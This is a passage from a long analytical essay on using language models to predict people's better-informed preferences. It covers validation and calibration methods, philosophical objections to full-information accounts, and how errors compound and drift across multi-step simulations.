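| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

Both models would correctly predict the results of ten separate experiments, each with one fact and a million participants. But for people who learn all ten facts, one model predicts a shift of 20 points and the other a shift of about 4, so at least one must be wrong by 8 points or more.

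Facts often overlap, which may make the halving model seem more realistic. Someone who knows that aid takes 1 percent of the budget learns little more from the cost per household. Facts can also strengthen one another, as when a voter learns that a vaccine is cheap and then that it works. A third model might predict that support rises with the first five facts and then falls because the rest concern waste. Single-fact experiments cannot show which of these models is right.

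An experiment that gives people several facts can distinguish the two models. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher needs about 9,800 people per group to do this reliably after two facts, about 260 after five, and about 40 after ten, because the models' predictions are further apart after more facts. Testing after more facts can therefore take fewer people, although each person has to read more.

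Giving people ten facts instead of one only adds more of the same kind of information. Deeper idealization also involves better reasoning and fuller imagination, and it may change what people want for its own sake, which most of the fact experiments did not test. Skill at one kind of prediction does not always carry over to another. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, but that AI was probably still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions.

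A prediction of someone's idealized preference is a conditional, causal forecast. It concerns how learning the facts would affect what she wants, not just what people who know them tend to want. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. This could show how much less accurate forecasts are on causal questions than on ordinary ones, at least in a game.

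### Experiences that no one could hold together

There may also be no preference at the end of the process for a model to predict. Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms the following year. All three doubted that anyone could have an accurate view of every life open to her.

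Sobel assumes that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them. She could live them one after another, but earlier lives would affect how she experienced later ones. His example, repeated in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it and, as crazy88 reports, Sobel thinks the process might drive her mad.

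Rosati's version concerns character. A review by Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already have certain sensibilities to appreciate either life fully, and the two lives require different ones. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument against the usual version of Railton's theory but thinks one interpretation of Railton avoids it.

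Loeb's worries were more practical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous gwern, he pointed out that learning enough might take lifetimes, and that a person's judgments might keep changing as they learned more.

Defenders have several replies, some of which gwern collects. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life without taking up its viewpoint, because she can know facts about what it is like. Gerald Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let her appreciate different viewpoints. Stephen Campbell would have her compare lives in pairs, since people make such comparisons all the time, and would accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. One commenter on the post suggests that when informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better for her. Tupa's reply addresses the central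 point of the dispute, but it is hard to believe in every case, because facts about grief or parenthood may leave out what a person needed to know to choose.

crazy88 argues that a parliament of simulated versions avoids the problem of amnesia, because each version lives only one life. The price is that no version has the experience to compare its own life with all the others.

Rosati also objects that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her, whether or not such an adviser is possible. In Norlin's example, a woman bluntly tells her friends their faults. Her adviser has to empathize with the friends to understand their discomfort, but the woman may lack empathy and so be unmoved by what the adviser wants. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates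 her. If the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, she will care somewhat about what her adviser wants.

Most of these arguments are about full information. Norlin says a theory based on everything a person is capable of knowing would avoid Rosati's arguments, and gwern quotes Mark Murphy's suggestion that a "more modest" condition might avoid Sobel's too. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being. He notes that neither Lewis nor Bernard Williams required full information, and that Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs.

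Some moderate steps also face this obstacle, though, because it depends on the kind of step as well as the number. A voter can learn a thousand facts about aid without any of them making her unable to understand another. But having one experience may prevent her from having a second as she would have if it had come first. For such experiences, the order matters, so Railton's hope that a long sequence of changes would lead to the same place in any order fails at the second step.

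A theory that gives up full information also loses the endpoint for judging whether each step is an improvement, since that depends on which facts count as relevant. For a modest theory, someone has to list those facts, perhaps by asking experts who disagree what a fair briefing would contain. A researcher can then try to measure a voter's preference after she reads the briefing. If the researcher instead asks a language model what the voter would want after living every life open to her, the model will still produce an answer. But if Sobel and Rosati are right, no such preference exists, so the answer can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

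### Two ways to validate a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated people. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model matches people in some cases and then uses it in related cases without further correction. In statistical calibration, she collects human answers in the case she is studying and uses them to remove the model's error. Arguing from success on one-step shifts to success on deep idealization is heuristic validation, applied to a case unusually different from the tested ones.

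Heuristic validation can fail even when a model is very accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but an analysis using its labels was biased by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This happens because errors matter most when they are related to what the researcher is studying. If a model's answers are 1 point too high whenever the prompt contains a fact and 1 point too low otherwise, its average error is zero but every predicted effect is 2 points too large.

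A researcher can do better by defining her target in advance. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton, who list a finite set of scenarios, choose some at random and test the model on those. Ten facts, for example, have 1,024 possible subsets. If the researcher shows people a random 50 of these and compares their responses with the model's predictions, she can estimate the model's average accuracy over all 1,024, with a confidence interval. This works even if the model memorized some of the scenarios or is systematically biased. But the estimate applies only to those subsets, not to predictions of what people would prefer after a year of study.

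Calibration corrects the predictions as well as grading them. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

corrected average = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average answer of a group of real people, M₁ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and M₂ is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. The researcher chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. Suppose 100 people read all ten facts and their average support for aid is 5.2 out of 10. The model predicts 6.0 for them and 6.3 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 5.2 − (6.0 − 6.3) = 5.5. This equals the model's prediction for the large group, 6.3, minus the 0.8 points by which it overestimated the average support of the 100 people.

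van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend this approach to randomized experiments. The researcher has predictions for every participant but observes the real outcomes of only some of them. Their estimates of the average treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples and even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions make the estimates more precise.

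So far the gains have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. Unlimited predictions would multiply the effective sample size by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved a correlation of about 0.2, which would give a gain of only about 4 percent.

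All of these methods need human answers from the target case. The 0.8 in the example is the model's error for people who have read ten facts, and a researcher can measure it only by asking such people. If she used the error from tests of single facts instead, the correction would be zero for both the adding model and the halving model, and their predictions after ten facts would still be 16 points apart. Some newer methods allow the people she asked to differ from the people she wants to know about, by giving more weight to those who resemble the target group. But weighting cannot help if nobody has ever been in the target condition.

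### How much support success gives

A model that cannot predict how people respond to one fact is unlikely to predict how they would respond to a hundred, so failure on single facts is strong evidence against it. Success gives some support, and the amount depends on how many different ways the model could have failed and how close the new case is to the ones tested. This is the best defence of testing models on single facts, and it is more modest than the argument from one-step shifts to deep idealization.

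A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference between passing and failing. Suppose one model in five can predict shifts after ten facts. Such a model passes an ordinary test on single facts 95 percent of the time. The others pass half the time, because a model can often pass through recall or by routinely predicting small shifts. Passing then raises the chance that a model can predict shifts after ten facts from 20 percent to 32 percent, while failing lowers it to about 2 percent.

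If the researcher adds tests with new facts, invented topics, irrelevant facts and pairs of facts, bad models might pass only 10 percent of the time. If good models still passed 95 percent of the time, passing would raise the chance that a model is good to 70 percent. The pairs matter a great deal because the other tests could not have distinguished the adding model from the halving one.

A model that fails the test may still be useful. If it overstates every effect by the same proportion, rescaling can correct it. If it wrongly assumes that a voter already knows the fact, it may still correctly predict what she would want after reading it. Researchers should therefore check the model's answers with and without the fact separately before rejecting it.

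Further experiments can partly show how far support extends beyond the cases already tested. A researcher could fit the rescaling to experiments with single facts, then test the model on sets of two, five and ten facts without refitting it. She could repeat this for another policy, and then with a film or a weekend of discussion instead of facts. If the predictions held for ten facts about aid and ten about prisons, she would have good reason to trust them for ten facts about pensions. She would have less reason to trust them for twenty facts, and much less for a year working in an aid-funded clinic.

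## How errors grow as simulated reflection continues

A researcher who wants to know what a voter would think after a year in an aid-funded clinic can have a model simulate the year in stages. The model predicts the voter's view after the first month, the researcher puts that answer into the next prompt as the voter's current view, and the model then predicts the second month. A mistake about the first month becomes part of the starting point for the second. Tests on a single step provide little evidence about this compounding error. Wali and Tayyab, for example, never showed their models the answers the models had given before the briefing, and left for future work the question of how a model revises an earlier answer.

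### The error after each step

Suppose that after three facts a voter's real support for aid is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the model predicted 55. A fourth fact raises her real support to 54. If her support had really been 55, the same fact would have raised it to 58. The model, starting from 55, predicts 59. Its error is still 5 points, but only 4 (58 − 54) remain from the old error, and 1 (59 − 58) is new.

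Let Eₙ be the size of the error after n steps. Let L be the largest factor by which a step can multiply the difference between two starting points, and let e be the largest new error that the model can make in a step. Then

Eₙ ≤ L × Eₙ₋₁ + e

If the simulation starts from the voter's true preference, applying this rule n times gives

Eₙ ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a general version that also covers processes that involve chance. The table shows the limit on the error when e is 1 point.

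| Steps | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 186.7 |

With L = 0.5, the error never reaches 2 points, however long the simulation runs. With L = 1.2, the limit on the error exceeds the length of the whole scale before the twentieth step, and from then on it excludes no possible error. These are worst cases, and new errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. But as Asadi and colleagues note, the worst case occurs in some simple processes.

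All three columns start at 1, so a one-step test cannot distinguish them. Even a test over many steps can miss the difference. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues compared two models of a toy car's position on a racetrack, measured from 0 to 1 along the track. The models' typical errors were almost the same over 50 steps, at 0.0125 and 0.0120, but were 0.54 and 0.029 over 300 steps. One model multiplied some deviations by 1.0122 at each step, and the other multiplied none by more than 0.9986.

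### What L means for reflection

L describes whether reflection moves different starting points closer together or further apart. Suppose the same voter could start with her support for aid at 50 or at 60. If learning what aid achieves would leave the two versions of her 5 points apart, L is 0.5 for that step. If it would raise her support by the same amount from either starting point, L is 1. If the version at 60 then read charities' reports while the version at 50 read about corruption, they might end up 12 points apart, which makes L 1.2.

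Nobody can observe the same person reflecting from two different starting opinions, but the deliberative poll in Dallas roughly shows what happens to groups. Over the weekend, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank to 0.69 times its original size on repealing the Affordable Care Act and grew to 1.08 times on the Green New Deal. These ratios are not estimates of L, because Democrats and Republicans differ in more than their starting opinions, but they suggest that L could be below 1 on some subjects and above 1 on others.

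A researcher can split the error in two ways, which use different values of L. The example of the fourth fact used the real voter's L and the model's new error from 55, where no real voter had been. A researcher could instead run the model from both 50 and 55. The difference between the two predictions depends on the model's L, and the new error is the model's error from 50, the voter's actual position. Asadi and colleagues proved that the limit holds for the smaller L, provided that the model's new error never exceeds e from any starting point.

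The second split is more useful in practice because a researcher can estimate the model's L without any human participants. She gives the model the same persona with support at 50 and then at 55, adds the same fact to both prompts, and compares the answers. But a low L does not guarantee accurate predictions. A model that predicted 70 for everyone after every fact would have an L of 0 and would carry no old errors forward, but it would be wrong by 20 points about a voter who ended at 50.

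### Bias and noise

New errors add up faster when they are the same at every step than when they vary randomly around zero. Suppose that L is 1. If a model adds 1 point too much at every step, its error after n steps is n points. If its errors are instead independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, their variances add up to n, so the standard deviation of the total is √n. After 100 steps, the constant bias produces an error of 100 points, while the random errors produce a typical error of 10. The table compares the two after ten steps for other values of L.

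| L | Bias of 1 point per step | Noise of 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 26.0 | 9.2 |

A researcher can also reduce noise by running the whole simulation many times and averaging the results, which does nothing to bias.

Some simulated people answer less consistently than real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports how often two answers to the same question fell on different sides of the scale's midpoint. The rate was 8.1 percent for real people asked ten days apart, and 14.9 to 18.1 percent for several standard kinds of persona run on the model Qwen. A simulated panel of those personas would therefore show changes of opinion where nothing had happened. On another model, Gemma, most kinds of persona switched sides less often than people do. Steadier answers are not necessarily more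 accurate, though. In the tests on field experiments, models that were wrong about a conclusion were usually wrong every time, which is the pattern bias produces.

Overshoot is also a bias. In survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects about 1.8 times as large as the real ones. Suppose five facts would each raise a voter's support by 2 points, taking it from 50 to 60 in total, and a model overshoots by that same factor every time. It predicts 3.6 points per fact and ends at 68. The five errors of 1.6 points add up to 8 points, whereas independent random errors of the same size would typically add up to 1.6 × √5, or about 3.6 points.

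The total error also depends on L, the factor by which each step multiplies the error already present. New errors of 1.6 points at each of five steps could add up to 3.1 points if L were 0.5 and to 11.9 if it were 1.2. Overshoot adds up most when the facts mainly push opinion in one direction, because overshoots in opposite directions partly cancel. If three facts each raised support by 2 points and two each lowered it by 2, the real change would be +2 and the predicted change +3.6. Dividing each prediction by 1.8 would remove the error only if the model overshot by that factor at every step.

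### Why later steps may be harder to predict

The calculation so far has optimistically assumed that new errors stay the same size. Experiments with single facts measure a model's errors about people as they are now. By the fifth step, the model has to predict the next response of a voter who knows five things about aid that few people know together, and whose simulated support is at 68 when it should be at 60. There may never have been anyone with her combination of beliefs, in which case the model's training data contains nothing about how such a person responds.

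Suppose that the new error grows by g for every point by which the simulation has already gone wrong. Then

Eₙ ≤ L × Eₙ₋₁ + (e + g × Eₙ₋₁) = (L + g) × Eₙ₋₁ + e

Unfamiliar territory thus has the same effect as a larger L. If L is 0.9 and g is 0, an initial e of 1 point leads to an error of at most 6.5 points after ten steps. If g is 0.2, the multiplier becomes 1.1 and the limit rises to 15.9 points. So even when real reflection would bring different starting points together, the errors in a simulation of it can grow faster and faster.

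### The origin in imitation learning

Roboticists encountered this problem much earlier. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a program that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, so its total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

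This is because one mistake may take the program somewhere the expert never went. A program that lets a car drift onto the grass has no examples of how to return to the road, so it may go wrong at every remaining step. With an ε of 1 percent over 50 steps, the program would make 0.5 mistakes on average if no mistake led to another. If mistakes do lead to others, the limit on that average is 50² × 0.01 = 25. The average can approach this limit if mistakes are most likely at the beginning, because nearly the whole task can then follow the first one.

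*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) assumes that the program's error rate is an average over situations the expert reaches, and that the loss at any single step has a fixed maximum. The limit covers the case where the program never recovers from a mistake. If an expert who took over after a mistake could get back to normal within a few steps, and the program's error rate stayed at ε in the situations it reached itself, the total loss would grow only in proportion to T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that on some tasks the total nonetheless grows quadratically for any learner, even one that can ask the expert questions along the way.

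Later work found both milder and more severe error growth. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe a finding by Foster and colleagues that task length may not matter at all when a program chooses among separate options, such as words or chess moves, and learns by a standard method also commonly used to train on text. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. This can happen even if the real process damps every disturbance, so long as the imitator responds smoothly and predictably to its situation.

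That differs from the first column of the table of errors, where L = 0.5 kept the total below 2, because Asadi and colleagues assumed small new errors from every starting point, while Simchowitz and colleagues assumed them only where the expert had been. A survey experiment supports only the second, weaker assumption. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation works well when the expert's examples are spread widely enough, because the program then learns what to do slightly off course. In a survey, this would mean testing each fact on people with unusual starting views as well as typical ones.

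None of these results transfers directly to reflection. A language model produces words, but the preference it describes can lie anywhere on a scale, so it isn't obvious which case applies. Even the most encouraging theorems assume that the learner has seen experts complete the whole task, as it can with recordings of people driving entire laps. No such recording exists of a person reflecting until she is fully informed.

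### Drift in long simulations

Recent simulations of public opinion have drifted without any event to cause it. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) turned 514 German survey respondents into personas with 57 attributes each and had GPT-4o mini simulate them for 16 rounds, each representing three months. In every round, the personas rated their support for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 1 to 6. They saw their own recent answers and the current level of support among the other personas. The prompt described each respondent's original answer as an important anchor that the persona should abandon only for a clear reason.

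In the version with no outside events, many personas still moved to the top of the scale. With German prompts and a neutral summary of each person, most of those who had started in the middle ended at 6. With English prompts instead, they were spread across 4, 5 and 6. The researchers set the model to give its most likely answer each time, so random variation cannot explain much of the movement. The personas' answers also fed into the support figures they saw in the next round, which could have reinforced any initial tilt. Torkayesh and colleagues had no later answers from the real respondents for comparison, but most undecided Germans would be very unlikely to become the policy's strongest supporters after three or four years without news.

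Different models drift in different directions. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) simulated groups of ten people with a range of opinions on subsidies for electric cars, scored from −1 to 1. In one condition, the simulated people answered the same six survey questions for 20 rounds without discussion, with a record of their own earlier answers. The standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47, then rose to 0.60 with gpt-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with claude-opus-5.

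If the change was steady, gpt-4.1 multiplied differences between personas by about 1.012 in each round and claude-opus-5 by about 0.94. Either change would be easy to overlook in a test of a single round. These factors are not quite values of L, because they compare different personas rather than one persona with two starting points. Without a human comparison group, we also can't tell which model was more accurate. But neither trend could count as idealization, because people learn nothing by merely answering a questionnaire again.

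Giving the personas firm commitments helped. In all five models that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested this way, every persona stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds without discussion. When the personas discussed the subject, 40 percent of claude-opus-5's ended on the other side. Firm commitments are also an awkward remedy for errors in simulated reflection, because the researcher wants to know which commitments the person would give up.

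*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) suggests one way that drift could arise. A common theory of group discussion predicts that opinions stay within their starting range. In some model families, opinions left that range, which the paper attributes to a hidden anchor, a position that the model's answers move towards whatever the starting opinions were. Suppose a voter's real support stays at 60, but the model's anchor is at 90 and each step moves her simulated support a tenth of the remaining distance. The error is 3 points after one step, which a test might well miss, and 19.5 after ten. The model's L is 0.9 here, so different starting points do converge, but on 90 instead of 60.

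Researchers can easily check for drift by adding empty steps, in which the persona reads nothing or reads about an unrelated topic such as gardening. After ten empty steps, the average preference should be about where it started. If it has shifted, the model is unfit for simulating ten steps with relevant content. A model that passes may still go wrong once the steps contain reasons.

### The order in which reasons arrive

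Two long simulations may differ partly because they accurately reflect how people's judgments depend on the order of questions. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about Al Gore first. Careful thought does not reliably remove such effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments as much as other academics', and that making them pause to consider the cases in different ways did not reduce the effect.

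The order in which someone reads facts can affect her final position, even if she responds sensibly to each one. In a simple model, a voter starts at 50, and each fact moves her halfway towards the position it favours. One fact favours 90 and another favours 10. If she reads the fact favouring 90 first, she moves to 70 and then to 40. If she reads it second, she moves to 30 and then to 60, so the order changes her final position by 20 points.

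Her L is 0.5, which looked ideal when error was the only concern, but each step halves the influence of old reasons along with old errors. After ten facts, the first has about a thousandth of the influence on her view, and the last has half. If each fact instead added a fixed amount to her support, order would make no difference, but errors would never fade. A voter who gave equal weight to her original view and to every fact would partly avoid both problems. She would move halfway towards the first fact, a third of the way towards the second, and so on, so order would not matter and old errors would fade slowly.

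Railton's chain of small changes leads to a single A+ only if people are more like the last voter than the first. A researcher can at least find out what a model assumes by simulating the same ten facts in many random orders. If the endpoints range from 40 to 60, reporting only one of them would be misleading.

### More than one reasonable endpoint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the problem is more fundamental than the order of facts. There are many ways to idealize someone, and he doubts that anything determines which one is correct.

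One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealized self would be an egoist who thinks he has seen the truth if the idealization includes reading the novel, and otherwise an altruist who thinks he has avoided brainwashing. Full information seems to require reading it, but that does not settle when he should read it or how much weight he should give his earlier values afterwards.

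Carlsmith argues that a person may also be torn or mistaken about how she should be idealized, so her own opinion may not settle the question. Asking what procedure she would choose if she were idealized is circular, because the answer depends on how one idealizes her before asking. If her idealized self approves of the procedure that produced it, that proves little, since a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

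Carlsmith allows that all the endpoints might still converge. If they do not, part of the spread between simulations reflects real differences between endpoints rather than error. Suppose that five reasonable procedures would leave a voter's support for aid at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and that a model predicts each endpoint with an independent error whose standard deviation is 5 points. The endpoints have a standard deviation of 14.1, so the predictions will typically have one of √(14.1² + 5²), or about 15. A perfect model would reduce this only to 14.1. A researcher who treated the whole spread as error would keep trying to improve a model that was already nearly as accurate as it could be, and averaging the five predictions to get about 60 would hide the fact that someone still has to choose among the procedures.

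The size of the error therefore also depends on the procedure. A prediction of 75 is 5 points from one of the voter's possible endpoints and 35 from another. Carlsmith thinks idealized selves can still be useful. Even if they disagree about much, they may all reject some options, and a person can treat that agreement as good advice. In the example, all five endpoints are well above 30, so an adviser could tell the voter that a severe cut would probably be a mistake by her own standards. It could then describe the alternatives for raising the budget or not, and leave that choice to her. Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create a person's values, so even a more accurate simulation could not make them for her.

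### Returning to real people

The most direct remedy for compounding error is to take real people through each stage after simulating it, measure their preferences and start the next prediction from those. With L at 1.2 and e at 1 point, ten simulated steps in a row can produce an error of 26 points. Starting again from real answers after the fifth step limits the error to 7.4 points, apart from the error in measuring those answers.

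Ross and colleagues designed a method called DAgger on a similar principle. The program drives, an expert says what she would have done in each situation the program reaches, and these corrections become new training examples. Under suitable conditions, the program's errors grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of the length. But a researcher cannot put a real voter into whatever state of mind a simulation has reached. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that even a simulated pendulum may reach a state that a real one cannot. Similarly, a simulated voter may hold a combination of beliefs that no real person could hold.

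Their solution uses recordings of the real process. They run the model from a recorded starting point, let it make errors, and train it to predict the next recorded state from its own mistaken one, so that it learns to correct itself. A researcher could do the same for preferences with a record of how people's views changed as they learned ten facts. The model would learn to correct itself for up to ten facts, but the record would contain no data for training it to correct errors after that.

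The researcher can also predict the endpoint directly, giving the model all five facts at once instead of chaining five predictions, so that errors in intermediate answers can't affect the result. Robot builders use a related technique called action chunking, in which a program commits to several actions before taking in new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this technique and the collection of more varied examples, because changing how the program learns cannot alone prevent errors from growing exponentially. A direct prediction can still be badly wrong about how facts combine. But if it puts the voter at 62 and the chain puts her at 68, the researcher knows that at least one of them is wrong.

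In some studies, researchers can restart each round. Proma and colleagues treated each of their three rounds as an independent sample, partly to prevent a model's mistakes in one round from affecting the next. This is a sensible way to measure errors separately, but their results therefore do not show how fast errors would have grown in a continuous simulation.

Researchers could use deliberative polls to check later stages of the simulation. They could simulate the Dallas weekend as a series of briefings and discussions and compare the final answers with the participants' own. They would need to decide in advance whether to predict participants' views at the end of the weekend or ten months later, when many of the changes had faded. Even if the final answers matched, the model might have overstated the effect of the briefings and understated that of the discussions by the same amount. These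 errors would no longer cancel out in a simulation with more reading and less talking, so it would be better to survey participants after each session as well.

Researchers can use long-running panel surveys to check at intervals whether a model's predictions about people stay accurate over decades. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which describes simulating such studies as an unsolved problem, uses an American panel that interviewed people in six waves between 1986 and 2019. But these panels record ordinary life, including illnesses, new jobs and forgotten facts, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at predicting what people would want if they had spent those decades becoming better informed.

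### Endorsement, uncertainty and stopping

When no group of people can go through the steps before the simulation does, the person being simulated might supervise it herself. The model would describe each step and its predicted effect, and continue only if she agreed that the change was an improvement. This would catch some gross errors. For example, she would object if the simulation had her give up all concern for her children after reading about school budgets.

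But she can judge only the description, and after a few steps the model has to explain reasons she has not yet learned. If the simulated version of her gives the approval instead, that is one more prediction, and any bias that shifted the simulated voter's view may also make her approve of the shift. Small steps can also hide a large change, since someone might accept 25 shifts of 2 points each but reject a single shift of 50. The real person should therefore review the whole path from time to time, as well as the latest step. Even then, the altruist and the egoist he might become would disagree about the novel, and his refusal to read it would not prove that reading it would be a mistake.

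A model should also report an uncertainty range that widens with each step. Suppose that L is 1, and that past tests suggest an unknown constant bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per step and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point at each step. The standard deviation of the total error after n steps is then √(0.25n² + n), which gives these 95 percent ranges.

| Steps | Range around the prediction |
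|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 |
| 5 | ±6.6 |
| 10 | ±11.6 |
| 25 | ±26.4 |
| 50 | ±50.9 |

By the fiftieth step, a prediction in the middle of the scale is compatible with any preference. The bias is smaller than the noise at first but accounts for nearly all the range by the end. The ranges depend on the assumption that errors at the fiftieth step resemble those that researchers measured at the first few steps. If L is really 1.2, the ranges are far too narrow.

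The remaining option is to stop the simulation before its assumptions become too doubtful. If an adviser can tolerate an error of 5 points and e is 1, the recursion allows five steps when L is 1 but only three when L is 1.2. When L is 0.5, it sets no limit, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. A rule could also limit how far the simulation goes beyond the last checkpoint with real people. For example, an adviser might use a model that has passed tests with ten facts to predict responses to fifteen, but not to a film or a year abroad. How far to go is a judgment call that should depend on the consequences of a wrong prediction, so an adviser suggesting a book can go further than one deciding how to spend someone's savings.

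Stopping too early also causes error. If ten facts would raise a voter's support for aid by 20 points in equal steps, an adviser that stops after five will be 10 points short of her better-informed preference, even if its predictions are perfect. Continuing makes sense only while the expected gain from another step is larger than the error it adds, and both become harder to estimate as the simulation moves further from real people.
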